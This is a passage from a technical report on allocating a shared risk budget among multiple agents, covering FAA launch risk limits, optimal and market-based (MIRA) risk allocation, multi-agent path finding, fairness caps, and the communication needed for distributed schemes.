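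When the FAA pooled the hazards, it also replaced the single budget for launch and reentry of a returning spacecraft with a separate budget of 1 × 10⁻⁴ for each. The FAA reasoned that the two are separate events, and that a shared limit made the reentry calculation depend needlessly on the chance of a failed launch. Earlier waivers had relied on a check of the spacecraft's condition in orbit before the operator decided whether to bring it down. A suborbital flight comes down without any such decision, so it keeps a single budget.

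How an authority divides a mission into phases therefore also determines how much risk the mission may take. The FAA's *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory* concerns SpaceX Starship flights that stop just short of orbit. The FAA classes these flights as suborbital and applies one risk limit to each whole flight. SpaceX asked for two limits, which would double the total risk permitted for the same flight.

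### The best split

None of these rules considers what an agent gains from its share. Suppose now that the authority knows every agent's cost, as in the three-agent example, where J_i = −a_i ln δ_i, a = (6, 3, 1) and S = 1%. To find the split with the lowest total cost, add a charge p for each unit of risk and minimise

−6 ln δ_1 − 3 ln δ_2 − ln δ_3 + p(δ_1 + δ_2 + δ_3 − S).

Setting the derivative with respect to each share to zero gives −a_i/δ_i + p = 0, so δ_i = a_i/p. The shares must add up to S, so 10/p = 0.01 and p = 1,000. The best shares are therefore 0.6%, 0.3% and 0.1%, in proportion to the a_i.

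The marginal benefit of risk, a_i/δ_i, is the rate at which the agent's cost falls as its share grows. The table gives this benefit for an increase of 0.01 percentage points.

| Agent | Benefit at an equal share of 0.333% | Best share | Benefit at the best share | Change in cost from equal to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.6% | 0.10 | −3.53 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.3% | 0.10 | +0.32 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 0.10 | +1.20 |

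At the equal split, moving 0.01 percentage points of risk from agent 3 to agent 1 makes agent 3 worse off by about 0.03 and agent 1 better off by about 0.18, so the group gains about 0.15. Further transfers help less and less, because extra risk benefits agent 1 less as its share grows, and giving up risk hurts agent 3 more as its share shrinks. Once the marginal benefits are equal, no transfer can make the group better off. An agent that has no use for more risk is an exception. Its marginal benefit is zero, and it should keep only the risk it actually takes.

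The common value is the price of risk. Here it is 1,000 per unit of probability, so raising S from 1% to 1.01% would lower the total cost by about 0.10.

Moving from the equal split to the best one lowers the total cost from 57.0 to 55.0. The group would need a joint budget of 1.22% to reach 55.0 with equal shares. The size of the reduction depends on how different the agents are. With a = (4, 3, 3), the best split would lower the cost by only 0.1, and an authority might reasonably keep the equal split.

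### Moving unused risk to where it helps

A real planner seldom has a formula for J_i. It has to work out a plan to learn what a given share is worth. Ono and Williams published a way of improving the shares and the plan in turn in 2008, under the name Iterative Risk Allocation. Their shares belonged to successive moments in the plan of a single vehicle, but the procedure is the same for agents under a central planner:

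1. Start with equal shares, S/N each, and find the cheapest plan that respects all the limits.
2. Calculate the risk that each agent actually takes under this plan. A limit binds if the agent uses its whole share.
3. Take part of the unused risk from every agent whose limit doesn't bind.
4. Divide what has been collected equally among the agents whose limits do bind.
5. Find the cheapest plan under the new shares, and repeat until the cost hardly changes.

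In the forest fire example, the tanker and the scout each start with half of the 0.1% budget and, as before, must stay about 33 metres clear of danger. Suppose the scout's sensors work best at 40 metres, where its risk is only 0.003%. The scout's limit then doesn't bind, but the tanker's limit keeps it from flying lower. If the planner moves half of the scout's unused risk to the tanker, the tanker's share rises to 0.073% and its clearance falls to 31.8 metres. The next round brings the clearance to 31.4 metres, and further rounds approach 31.0, where the tanker has all the risk the scout doesn't need. Moving all the unused risk at once would be quicker here, but it would make the scout's limit bind, and the procedure would then treat the scout as an agent that needs more.

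The cost can't rise from one round to the next. Agents that gave up risk still have at least as much as they were using, and the others have more than before, so the old plan is still allowed under the new shares. The lowest-cost allowed plan therefore can't cost more than the old one. Since the cost also has a lower bound, it must converge. The shares add up to no more than S in every round, so a planner that runs out of time can safely use the latest plan.

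But the cost may not settle at its lowest possible value. In the three-agent example, every agent can always use more risk, so all three limits bind at the equal split. With no unused risk to collect, the procedure stops in the first round at a cost of 57.0 instead of 55.0. It can find unused risk, but it doesn't compare how much different agents gain from the risk they use.

### Choosing the shares and the plan together

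Ono and colleagues later avoided that limitation by having a solver choose the shares and the plan together. This works well if the problem is convex, meaning that a blend of any two allowed plans is also allowed, and its score is at least as good as the same blend of their scores. In a convex problem, a plan that no small change can improve is the best one.

Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard (2019), in *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises*, list conditions under which the problem is convex when the errors are normally distributed. The function being minimized must be convex, the agent's expected position must depend linearly on its controls, and the required probability of success must be above 50%. The last condition keeps every share below one half, where each further increase in a share reduces the safety margin by less, as convexity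 requires. For example, raising a share from 0.05% to 0.1% reduces the margin from 3.29 to 3.09 standard deviations, but reducing it by about the same amount again, to 2.88, requires raising the share to 0.2%.

Obstacles make the planning problem non-convex. A vehicle can pass a storm on the left or the right, but the average of those two routes goes through the storm. Ono and colleagues handle this with branch and bound. Their planner chooses a side of the obstacle for each moment, solves the resulting convex problem, and discards whole groups of choices once it can show that none will beat the best plan found so far. A second branch-and-bound search chooses when the vehicle should reach each goal.

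Their planner can also keep separate budgets for different kinds of failure. In one example, a passenger aircraft is allowed a 1% probability of missing its sightseeing stop or its destination, but only a 0.0001% probability of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. Pooling made sense for rocket launches because a serious injury counts the same whatever causes it. A missed stop and a flight into a storm have no such common unit, and under a pooled limit the planner could accept a higher risk of entering a storm in exchange for a lower risk of missing a stop.

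An older approach treats the errors of all the agents as one point in a space with a dimension for each agent. It draws an ellipsoid that contains the point with probability 1 − S and requires the plan to be safe at every point inside it. Li and colleagues note that this is generally more conservative than the union bound. For ten agents with independent, normally distributed errors and S = 1%, the ellipsoid requires a margin of 4.82σ for each agent, and the chance that any of them fails is then only about 0.0007%. Equal shares under the union bound require only 3.09σ, which removes most of the ellipsoid's excess conservatism. Ono and colleagues still call the remainder "non-negligible", and optimised shares reduce it where agents or moments differ.

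Optimising the shares doesn't remove the slack in the union bound. Li and colleagues measured this slack in a simulation where a controller moved two masses, joined by a spring and a damper, towards a boundary over 20 steps while random forces disturbed them. They required a 60% chance that neither mass would ever cross the boundary. With optimised shares, 95.8% of 10,000 runs stayed safe, so the controller used only about a tenth of its 40% risk budget. This is probably because a mass that is over the boundary at one step is often still over it at the next, and the union bound counts both steps.

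Their alternative breaks the linked errors down into independent components and divides the permitted risk among those. Because the components are independent, the method can multiply probabilities instead of adding them. It brought the share of safe runs down to 77.4%, much closer to the required 60%, and reduced the controller's cost from 730 to 598. However, it requires knowing how the errors are linked. The new problem is also not convex in general, and in a second example it took an average of 4.9 seconds to solve, compared with 1.8.

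Risk budgets of 40% are far larger than any aircraft operator would accept, and slack matters less when shares are small. Raising a share from 1% to 10% shortens the safety margin from 2.33σ to 1.28σ, while raising one from 0.01% to 0.1% shortens it only from 3.72σ to 3.09σ.

### Risk allocation in current control systems

*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, by Barbosa and Löfberg, applies the idea to model predictive control, in which a program plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, measures what happened and plans again. Barbosa and Löfberg argue that shares fixed in advance are often too cautious here, because the best division may change as the system moves.

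Their program also chooses a feedback law, a rule for how later controls will respond to future disturbances. A vehicle that strongly corrects its course strays less, so its σ is smaller. The safety margin is σ multiplied by a number that depends on the share, and this product makes the problem non-convex when the program chooses the feedback law and the shares together. A common approach is to alternate between improving the shares with the feedback law fixed and improving the feedback law with the shares fixed. Barbosa and Löfberg object that such methods are not guaranteed to converge, even to a plan that is best among its close neighbours.

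One method computes a list of feedback laws beforehand. An optimization program then selects one law from the list and sets the shares in the same calculation. The method replaces the function that turns a share into a margin with an approximation that standard solvers can handle, and uses branch and bound to search the possible selections. The program can only choose a law on the list, so the list has to be varied enough to include a good one. The method was demonstrated on a path-planning problem.

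The method assumes that disturbances follow a normal distribution. Some earlier controllers assumed only a known mean and variance and used the Cantelli–Chebyshev inequality, which holds for any distribution. Under that inequality, a share of 0.1% requires a margin of 31.6σ, about ten times the 3.09σ needed for normal errors. Few vehicles could do useful work that far from every boundary, but an operator who assumes normal errors needs evidence that extreme errors are as rare as a normal distribution implies.

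Replanning creates a further problem when the budget covers a whole mission. This kind of controller limits the risk over one planning period, and the full limit is available again with each new plan. If a mission consists of a hundred consecutive periods and each uses its full 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure is nearly 10%. To hold the whole mission to 0.1%, the planner has to subtract the risk already taken and divide only what is left among the remaining steps.

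### The price of central control

A planner that optimises the shares needs a model of every agent, and a wrong model can raise the total cost by more than a correct one would lower it. Suppose the planner in the three-agent example confuses agents 1 and 3, and gives 0.1% to the agent that should have 0.6%. The total cost is then 7.0 units higher than with equal shares, whereas the correct split lowers it by only 2.0 units. An authority that isn't sure which agents benefit most from risk may do better to divide the budget equally.

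That mistake wastes effort but leaves the group safe, because the shares still add up to 1%. A mistake about the risk itself can make the group unsafe. If the tanker has a share of 0.09% and the planner assumes σ is 10 metres, it lets the tanker fly with a clearance of 31.2 metres. If σ is really 12 metres, the tanker's risk is about 0.47%, nearly five times the budget for both aircraft. Any method that turns probabilities into margins can make this error, but a central planner may apply the same faulty model to every agent.

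The computation also grows with the number of agents, and steeply when there are obstacles. To avoid one rectangular obstacle, a vehicle must be beyond one of the obstacle's four sides at each moment. Over ten moments, that gives 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. If the shares are fixed, the routes of two vehicles that share only the budget can be planned separately, with about two million combinations in all. If one planner chooses the shares and both routes together, there are about a trillion. Branch and bound rules out most of these without examining them one by one, but it isn't guaranteed to do so quickly.

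This method depends on a single planner, so, as with the vote counter, the chance that it issues unsafe shares must be subtracted from the joint budget first. A planner that merely stops working is less dangerous, because the last set of shares still adds up to S and the agents can keep following it, though those shares may no longer suit their situation. Changing the shares requires care because messages can be lost. If the tanker receives its increase to 0.09% but the message cutting the scout to 0.01% is lost, the scout keeps its old 0.05% and the total is 0.14%. The planner should therefore send the cuts first, and raise a share only after the agents giving up risk have confirmed their new limits.

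## Can agents trade risk among themselves?

A central planner can find the best split only if it knows what every agent would gain from more risk. *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement* (Ono and Williams, 2009) removes that requirement with a method called Market-based Iterative Risk Allocation (MIRA). A coordinator announces a price for risk, each agent replies with the amount it wants at that price, and the coordinator adjusts the price until the requests add up to the joint budget. The agents trade only through the coordinator and don't see each other's plans.

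### From one joint problem to N small ones

Let J_i(δ_i) be the lowest cost that agent i can reach with a share δ_i. The joint problem is to minimise J_1(δ_1) + … + J_N(δ_N) while keeping δ_1 + … + δ_N ≤ S. Only the budget ties the agents together, so replace it with a charge of p per unit of risk and minimise

J_1(δ_1) + … + J_N(δ_N) + p(δ_1 + … + δ_N − S).

At a given price, pS is a constant. The remaining terms separate into N problems, one for each agent:

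minimise J_i(δ_i) + pδ_i.

The solution is agent i's demand for risk at price p. The coordinator looks for the clearing price, at which total demand equals S. If total demand is below S even at a price of zero, the price is zero and the budget doesn't restrict anyone. If the risks of the agents' safest plans add up to more than S, no price can bring total demand down to S.

To see why the result matches the central optimum, let δ_i* be agent i's choice at the clearing price and δ_i' any other share. Because δ_i* is the agent's best choice,

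J_i(δ_i*) + pδ_i* ≤ J_i(δ_i') + pδ_i'.

Adding these inequalities over all the agents gives total payments of pS on the left and, if the other split respects the budget, at most pS on the right. The total cost on the left therefore can't exceed the total cost on the right, so no split within the budget has a lower total cost than the market's. A central planner that relies on the union bound would choose a split with the same total cost. MIRA relies on that bound too, so it leaves the same slack.

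This argument assumes that a clearing price exists. Convexity ensures that one does, though the argument doesn't otherwise use it. Suppose an agent has one plan that needs a share of 0.2% and another that needs 0.4%. In a convex problem, the plan halfway between them needs no more than 0.3% and costs no more than the average of the two. Each further increase of the same size in the share therefore lowers the cost by no more than the one before, and the agent asks for less as the price rises. *Robust, Goal-directed Plan Execution with Bounded Risk* (Ono, 2012) proves that demand also changes without jumps, so it can't skip over S.

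### Finding the price

In the three-agent example, agent i asks for a_i/p, the same formula that the central planner used. The coordinator doesn't know the a_i and sees only the replies:

| Announced price | Agent 1 asks for | Agent 2 asks for | Agent 3 asks for | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.20% | 0.60% | 0.20% | 2.00% |
| 2,000 | 0.30% | 0.15% | 0.05% | 0.50% |
| 1,250 | 0.48% | 0.24% | 0.08% | 0.80% |
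| 875 | 0.69% | 0.34% | 0.11% | 1.14% |
| 1,000 | 0.60% | 0.30% | 0.10% | 1.00% |

A price of 500 is too low and 2,000 is too high, so the clearing price lies between them. The coordinator can repeatedly try the midpoint of the range and discard the half that can't contain the clearing price. Eleven steps narrow the range to less than one unit, and it contains 1,000, the price that the central planner calculated from the agents' formulas.

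Economists call this kind of search tâtonnement, or a Walrasian auction. In the textbook version, the price moves in proportion to the excess demand:

new price = old price + λ × (total demand − S).

This converges if λ is small enough, but Ono and Williams point out that the coordinator can hardly know in advance how small that is. In the example, with a starting price of 500 and λ = 1,000, the first step raises the price by only 10, and it takes more than 300 rounds to come within 1% of the clearing price. With λ = 300,000, the price jumps from 500 to 3,500, then to 1,357 and 568, and doesn't settle.

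MIRA instead uses Brent's method, a standard way of finding where a function crosses zero. Like the midpoint search, it keeps a range that must contain the answer, but it picks the next price by fitting a line or curve through the prices already tried. When this gives a poor guess, it halves the range instead. It doesn't need λ or information about how steeply demand falls. Ono and Williams knew of no earlier use of it for tâtonnement, probably because economists want to model real markets, where prices don't move this way.

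### MIRA in simulation

Ono and Williams first tried MIRA on the two aircraft over the forest fire, with a penalty for flying high that was 100 times greater for the tanker than for the scout. The tanker received 99.2% of the 0.1% risk budget, and the scout received the other 0.8%. The tanker's share is close to the 99.0% that the logarithmic formula gives for a = (100, 1). The total penalty was within 0.01% of the central planner's.

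They then measured computing times on flights over randomly generated ground, averaged over ten runs for each group size:

| Agents | Central planner | Proportional price steps | MIRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.9 s | 80.6 s | 6.4 s |
| 4 | 63.8 s | 540.5 s | 18.1 s |
| 8 | 318.5 s | 797.8 s | 37.5 s |

With eight agents instead of two, the central planner took 23 times as long and MIRA about six times as long. MIRA slows down as the group grows because the coordinator has to wait for the slowest agent in every round. Williams and Ono report that the coordinator's own work typically takes less than 0.1% of the computing time.

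The times leave out communication delay, and the agents shared only the budget. If they had also needed to avoid one another, the joint problem would not have separated so neatly. A later comparison by Ono, with groups of 2 to 128 agents, was less favourable to MIRA, which was slower than the central planner below eight agents and faster above. According to the fitted curves, MIRA takes about 16 seconds with two agents and 20 with sixteen, while the central planner takes about 2 and 170. Ono held MIRA to a stricter stopping rule than the central planner, which may explain part of the less favourable result. The number of price rounds stayed near 40 regardless of group size, so if each exchange of messages took a second, communication alone would add about 40 seconds.

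For vehicles that must replan while moving, Ono dropped the price search. At each planning cycle, the vehicles instead divide the available risk in proportion to their remaining distances to the goal, and each needs to plan at most twice. This rule is fast enough to finish in time, but it ignores how much each vehicle gains from taking risk.

### Sharing a budget among agents that can collide

*Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (Parimi and Williams, 2026) extends shared risk budgets to multi-agent path finding, the problem of getting every agent to its goal on a common map without collisions. The map is a network of waypoints built from an agent's recorded experience, and neural networks estimate the length and risk of each link. Earlier planners of this kind deleted every link whose risk exceeded a threshold. If a goal can be reached only through such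 a link, deleting it makes the mission impossible, even when the total risk would stay within the group's budget.

The new planner extends Conflict-Based Search, which first finds a path for each agent separately. If two agents would collide, the search opens two branches. Each branch bars one agent from the collision point at that moment and finds that agent a new path. The search continues from the branch whose paths have the lowest total length. Parimi and Williams added a set of risk shares to every branch and allowed each agent only paths that fit its share. When an agent has no such path, the planner tries to redistribute the budget before it abandons the branch.

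EQUIRIS, one of their two methods, moves surplus risk to agents in deficit. Suppose three agents hold 10 units of risk each, and their safest paths need 16, 5 and 7 units. Agent 1 is 6 units short, while agents 2 and 3 can spare 5 and 3. EQUIRIS gives agent 1 exactly 6 units, collecting from the others in a fixed order, 5 from agent 2 and then 1 from agent 3. The new shares are 16, 5 and 9. Agent 2's share now covers only its safest path, however long that path is, even if agent 3 could have given up some of that risk with a smaller increase in path length.

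WALRIS, the other method, divides the budget by putting a price on risk. If the budget covers the risk of every agent's shortest path, each agent receives the amount its own path needs. Otherwise, WALRIS searches for a price by repeatedly halving the price range, for at most 20 rounds. At each price, an agent compares its current share with shares larger and smaller by 5% of the joint budget. It chooses the one with the lowest sum of path length and price times risk. Among the sets of shares that fit the budget, WALRIS keeps the one with the shortest total path length.

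Parimi and Williams generated 1,500 problems in five environments (a simple two-dimensional map and four simulated indoor scenes), with five or ten agents and three levels of difficulty. For each problem they set five budgets, ranging from the total risk of the safest joint plan to that of the shortest. At the tightest budget, EQUIRIS succeeded 74% of the time on the simple map and 76% in the indoor scenes, and WALRIS was more robust. With slightly looser budgets, both methods succeeded almost every time. WALRIS also found shorter paths at medium and large budgets. A competing planner that charged a fixed price for risk, learned during training, often failed when the budget was tight. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from adjusting the price to the budget.

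In a further test on hard problems with ten agents, fixed equal shares never succeeded at any budget. The starting split hardly mattered as long as the planner could change it later. At the tightest budget, failure was almost guaranteed, because equal shares can then work only if every agent's safest path carries the same risk. The failures at looser budgets are stronger evidence against fixed equal shares. Every agent has to reach its goal, so with equal shares the mission fails if even one agent needs more than a tenth of the budget.

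However, "risk" in these experiments is not a probability of failure. An agent at distance h from the nearest obstacle collects a cost of

2 − 2h/r

if h is at most a set radius r, and nothing if it is farther away. An agent that spends ten steps at half the radius collects 10 points, whether or not it was ever likely to crash. Such costs add up exactly, without the union bound, but keeping their sum under a limit doesn't establish how often agents will hit something. The planner also sees only the networks' estimates of these costs. Parimi and Williams acknowledge this and suggest calibrating the estimates against real failure rates.

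Neither method is complete (guaranteed to find a solution if one exists) or guaranteed to find the best solution. EQUIRIS tries one redistribution and abandons the branch if that fails. WALRIS considers only small changes in each share. If an agent needs an extra 20% of the joint budget to take a shortcut, an extra 5% doesn't help, so the agent has no reason to move gradually towards the share it needs.

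### When risk comes in lumps

Even a perfect search may find no clearing price when agents choose between separate routes. Suppose two identical aircraft share a risk budget of 1%. Each can fly direct in 10 minutes with a risk of 0.8%, or take a 16-minute detour with a risk of 0.1%. The direct route saves 6 minutes for an extra 0.7 percentage points of risk, so each aircraft chooses it whenever the price is below 6/0.007, or about 857 minutes per unit of probability. Below that price both fly direct, for a total risk of 1.6%, and above it both take the detour, for a total of 0.2%. Sending one aircraft each way would use 0.9% and save 6 minutes over two detours, but the price alone can't produce that split. At the threshold price both aircraft are indifferent, so the coordinator has to choose which one flies direct.

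Small differences between agents help because the agents then switch at different prices. If one aircraft saved slightly more time than the other, there would be a price at which only that one took the direct route. When agents switch one at a time, the unused budget is smaller than the risk the next agent would add by switching. Lumpiness therefore matters less in a large group where no single choice takes up much of the budget.

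Some useful plans won't be chosen at any price on risk. In one of Ono's examples, a single vehicle crosses a room. With a 0.1% limit on the risk of hitting an obstacle, the best plan cost 3.84. With a 1% limit it cost 3.64, and with 10% the vehicle could take a narrow passage that cut the cost to 1.21. The first increase saved 0.22 per percentage point of risk and the second saved 0.27, so the returns to risk rose instead of falling. If the vehicle chose among these three plans with a price on risk, it would always prefer either the safest or the riskiest to the middle one, even though the middle one is the best plan for a 1% budget.

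One way around the problem is to alternate between routes. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) tests this in simulated navigation around a zone where contact is likely, and reports that the average contact rate stayed within the budget as the budget fell from 0.30 to 0.02. At budgets of 0.20 and 0.10, mixing two routes across trips gave an average cost of 25.49, compared with 29.35 for the best single plan that met the budget. But only the average stayed within the budget, and individual runs could exceed it. An operator who accepts a 10% risk on every trip may not accept trips that alternate between 2% and 18%.

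*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) uses the same kind of averaging for trees of language-model agents, with one price for risk and another for computing. It limits the expected risk charge across many episodes, and the resulting prices guide each agent's choice of mode. In *Multiple-response agents* (2025), each agent returns several responses, and the coordinator blends them into an approximate solution that respects the shared limits, typically within a few tens of rounds. Blending suits quantities such as power or fuel, but not routes that pass on either side of a storm, because the blended route could go through it.

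### Who bears the risk?

A clearing price equalises what the agents gain from a little more risk, but it doesn't limit how unequal their shares become. In the simulated fire mission, the tanker's share was 124 times the scout's. The imbalance may not matter there because nobody is aboard either aircraft, but Ono and Williams also have crewed missions in mind, where losing one crew member counts as failure. A tanker crew could reasonably object to carrying nearly all the danger because the operator gave its work a weight of 100.

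Parimi and Williams defend unequal shares with the case of a search-and-rescue team in which one agent has to enter a hazardous area. If a plan assigns one agent too much risk, they suggest tightening the joint budget, but this can raise the total cost substantially. In the three-agent example, reducing agent 1's share from 0.6% to 0.5% this way requires cutting S to 0.83%. The total cost rises by 1.8, which cancels most of the 2.0 reduction from moving away from equal shares, and the split stays at 6 : 3 : 1.

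A direct cap of 0.5% on each agent's share works better. With the cap, Agent 1 requests 0.5% at any price up to 1,200. The clearing price falls to 800, and the other two agents receive 0.375% and 0.125%. The total cost rises by only 0.2. The agents can apply the cap themselves, so the coordinator still doesn't need to know anything about their plans.

Payments can also make an unequal split more acceptable. In MIRA the charge pδ_i exists only in the calculation, but suppose the agents had different owners, started with a third of the budget each, and traded risk for real money at the price of 1,000. If one unit of cost is worth one unit of money, agent 3 sells 0.233 percentage points for 2.33, which more than covers its extra cost of 1.20. Agent 1 pays 2.67 and saves 3.53, and agent 2 gains slightly. All three do better than with equal shares, provided that the owners state their demand honestly.

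Bystanders take no part in this trade, and paying the scout's owner does nothing for them. If S limits only the probability of losing an aircraft, a crash in an empty forest counts the same as one in a village, and the tanker will fly over the village whenever that saves time without making a crash more likely. The operator can set a separate budget for harm to bystanders, with its own price. Ono extends MIRA to several budgets, but Brent's method can find only one price at a time, and the methods that adjust several together converge only under stricter conditions. The operator can also cap the risk to each person on the ground, as the FAA does for rocket launches, and let the agents trade the remaining risk within that cap.

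## What must the agents tell each other?

In a price search, the agents don't have to hand over their plans, but each sends many small messages instead of one large one. The table compares the schemes for 100 agents. It assumes 20 rounds for both the price search and the exchange between neighbours, in which each agent deals directly with two others. For the shared ledger, it assumes ten actions per agent.

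| Scheme | Messages | How often | Count for 100 agents | What others learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | The operator sends each agent its share | Once, before the start | 100 | Nothing about the agents |
| Central optimisation | Each agent sends the planner a full model and gets back a share | At every replanning | 200, half of them whole models | Everything in the model |
| Price scheme | The coordinator sends a price and each agent replies with its demand | Every round | 4,000 | One point on each agent's demand curve per round |
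| Surplus transfer | Each agent sends the planner the risk of its safest plan and gets back a share | At every redistribution | 200 | How little risk each agent can manage with |
| Auction | Each agent sends the auctioneer a list of bids and gets back a share | At every auction | 200, half of them lists | Demand at every listed price |
| Exchange between neighbours | Each agent sends its marginal benefit to two neighbours | Every round | 4,000 | The neighbours learn how much the agent gains from risk |
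| Shared ledger | Each agent sends a request, gets an answer and reports the outcome | Every action | 3,000 | The time and risk of every action |

Agents with fixed shares don't need to exchange messages during operation. Identical agents can each calculate their own share from S and N using Ponda and colleagues' rule for team scores.

A price search has to wait for the slowest agent in every round, while a central planner has to wait for everyone only once. If each of 100 agents independently has a 1% chance of replying late, all of them reply on time in only 37% of rounds. This waiting matters more than the amount of data, since 4,000 numbers at eight bytes each come to only 32 kilobytes.

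Agents in the scheme of Ono and Williams exchange only prices and demands, but an agent that asks for a share δ_i at price p still reveals that its marginal benefit at that share is p. In the three-agent example, a coordinator that knew the form of the cost function could compute a_1 from a single reply. Agent 1 asks for 1.20% at a price of 500, so a_1 = 0.012 × 500 = 6. Without knowing that form, the coordinator could still learn the slope of the agent's cost curve at 20 points from 20 replies, but not the route or tactics behind it.

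### How few numbers are enough?

Economists have studied this question because markets seem to coordinate people with very little information. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, trace the idea to Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices summarise local knowledge too vast to send to a central planner. Mount and Reiter (1974), among others, turned this idea into a theorem. They considered how many numbers someone must announce for the agents, each looking only at its own preferences, to confirm that an allocation is efficient. The set of possible announcements is called the message space, and its dimension is how many numbers each announcement contains. In an economy with convex preferences, no scheme that meets a continuity condition needs fewer numbers than a market does.

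For 100 agents with one joint budget, the market's announcement consists of 99 shares and one price. The last share can be left out because the shares must add up to S. Each agent checks that its own share is the best one for it at that price. Confirming the split therefore takes 100 numbers, although finding it took 4,000.

The continuity condition stops agents from packing several numbers into one by interleaving their digits. For example, an agent could send 0.59 and 0.10 as the single number 0.5190. But if noise changed this to 0.5200, the receiver would unpack 0.50 and 0.20, so a tiny error in the message would cause large errors in the unpacked numbers. How one rules out such tricks affects whether the theorem holds. Walker, in *On the informational size of message spaces*, shows that it holds under some definitions of informational efficiency, including the one Walker considers best,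 and fails under others.

Nisan and Segal prove that any exchange of messages that establishes the best split must also reveal supporting prices, at which every agent would choose its own part of that split. This holds even for schemes with no explicit prices. Suppose an outsider wants to confirm that 0.6%, 0.3% and 0.1% is the best split in the three-agent example. The outsider has to rule out an improvement from moving 0.01 percentage points of risk from agent 3 to agent 1. The messages set an upper limit on agent 1's gain from the move and a lower limit on agent 3's loss. Each agent knows only its own costs, so the largest possible gain and the smallest possible loss could occur together. The outsider can therefore be sure only if the largest possible gain is no larger than the smallest possible loss. Any number between them is then a price for this amount of risk at which neither agent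 wants to trade. With the true costs, the gain is 0.099 and the loss is 0.105. The clearing price of 1,000 charges 0.10 for this amount of risk, which is between the two.

The proof assumes honest agents, so the need for prices has nothing to do with preventing lies. It also doesn't promise that the prices will be simple. One price is enough if every agent's returns from risk diminish. Three changes to the problem can make a few numbers insufficient:

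- **Returns that don't diminish.** If two agents divide a budget of 1,000 small units, finding the exact best split can take 1,000 numbers, as many as a full description of one agent's benefits. With a continuously divisible budget, no finite number is enough. A good approximation is far cheaper. Each agent can round its benefits to the nearest hundredth of the largest possible benefit and report the points, at most 100, where the rounded figure rises. That takes about 1,000 bits per agent, and the resulting split falls short of the best by at most two hundredths.
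- **Permissions that matter in combination.** Suppose an operator issues 30 separate permissions, such as entry to a certain zone at a certain hour, and their value to an agent depends on which others it holds. There are more than a billion combinations, and exact efficiency requires a price for each. With two agents, even guaranteeing more than half of the attainable benefit takes at least 155 million bits in the worst case. A network could carry that, but the figure roughly doubles with each further permission. Giving all 30 to the agent that values the whole set most already guarantees half.
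- **Agents that care about each other's shares.** If one aircraft's risk changes what another gains, the supporting prices may have to cover whole splits instead of single shares. There are 66 ways to divide ten units of risk among three agents, and 92,378 ways to divide them among ten.

The first difficulty therefore matters little to an operator who can accept a slightly inefficient split. The other two are better reasons to plan centrally, or to fix the shares and accept the waste.

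### What if the search stops early?

In the three-agent example, the agents demand risks of 1.2%, 0.6% and 0.2% at a price of 500. If the connection fails then and the agents act on their latest replies, the group takes a risk of 2%, twice its budget. Even a completed search can end slightly above the limit, because Ono and Williams's algorithm stops once total demand is within a set tolerance above or below S. A coordinator with a tolerance of 0.01 percentage points should therefore aim for 0.99%.

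The agents can keep their old shares until the coordinator confirms new ones, as they would if a central planner stopped working. If they need new shares before the search is finished, the coordinator can scale the latest demands down to fit the budget. Halving the demands at a price of 500 gives 0.6%, 0.3% and 0.1%, which is the best split in this example because every demand is proportional to 1/p. With other cost functions, the scaled shares would still fit the budget but might not be the best split, and an agent whose safest plan needs more than its scaled share would have no plan it could use.

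A coordinator can also start from a high price and lower it. Total demand is 0.5% at a price of 2,000, 0.8% at 1,250 and 0.91% at 1,100, so the agents could safely stop after any of these rounds. Lost messages are also safe, because an agent that misses a price cut keeps a smaller share than it could have had. But stopping early leaves risk unused, which makes the total cost higher than that of the best split by 6.9 at a price of 2,000, 2.2 at 1,250 and 1.0 at 1,100. Equal shares cost only 2.0 more than the best split, so a group that expects to lose contact early may do better by starting from equal shares and improving them.

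### Keeping every step within the budget

Several recent algorithms work that way. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2024) object in *Achieving violation-free distributed optimization under coupling constraints* that most distributed methods respect a joint limit only in the long run. For example, *An Accelerated Distributed Optimization with Equality and Inequality Coupling Constraints* (2025) shrinks the excess faster, but after many rounds its bound on the excess still only halves when the number of rounds doubles. An agent that has to act after round 20 needs a limit that is already safe by then.

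Doostmohammadian and Pequito (2025), in *Distributed Allocation and Resource Scheduling Algorithms Resilient to Link Failure*, avoid the problem by having neighbours shift budget in pairs. Let b_i be agent i's marginal benefit from risk. In the simplest version of their rule, each round changes the agent's share to

new δ_i = δ_i + η × (sum of b_i − b_j over all neighbours j),

where the step size η sets how much risk moves at once. Whatever agent i gains from agent j, agent j loses to agent i, so the total stays at S in every round.

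In the three-agent example, the marginal benefits at equal shares are 1,800, 900 and 300. With every agent connected to the other two and η = 5 × 10⁻⁷, the first round moves the shares to 0.453%, 0.318% and 0.228%. After four rounds they are 0.575%, 0.322% and 0.103%, which is close to the best split. The group could have stopped safely at any point.

A constant total does not guarantee that the agents stay within the budget. If η were ten times larger, the first round would give the agents 1.53%, 0.18% and −0.72%. These still sum to 1%, but no agent can take negative risk, so the other two could together take 1.72%. Doostmohammadian and Pequito add a penalty to each agent's cost function, which discourages shares outside its permitted range but does not rule them out. For a safety budget, no agent should give away so much that its remaining share is less than the risk of its safest plan.

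The method tolerates poor connections. In simulations with 50 agents, it still converged when each link failed 92% of the time, though more slowly. Longer delays require smaller steps. With a step size of 2, the shares settled when messages were up to two rounds late, but not when they were up to four or six rounds late. With a step size of 0.5, they settled in all three cases. These results assume that both agents in a pair apply the same transfer. Since messages can be lost, the giver should again reduce its own share before it sends the transfer.

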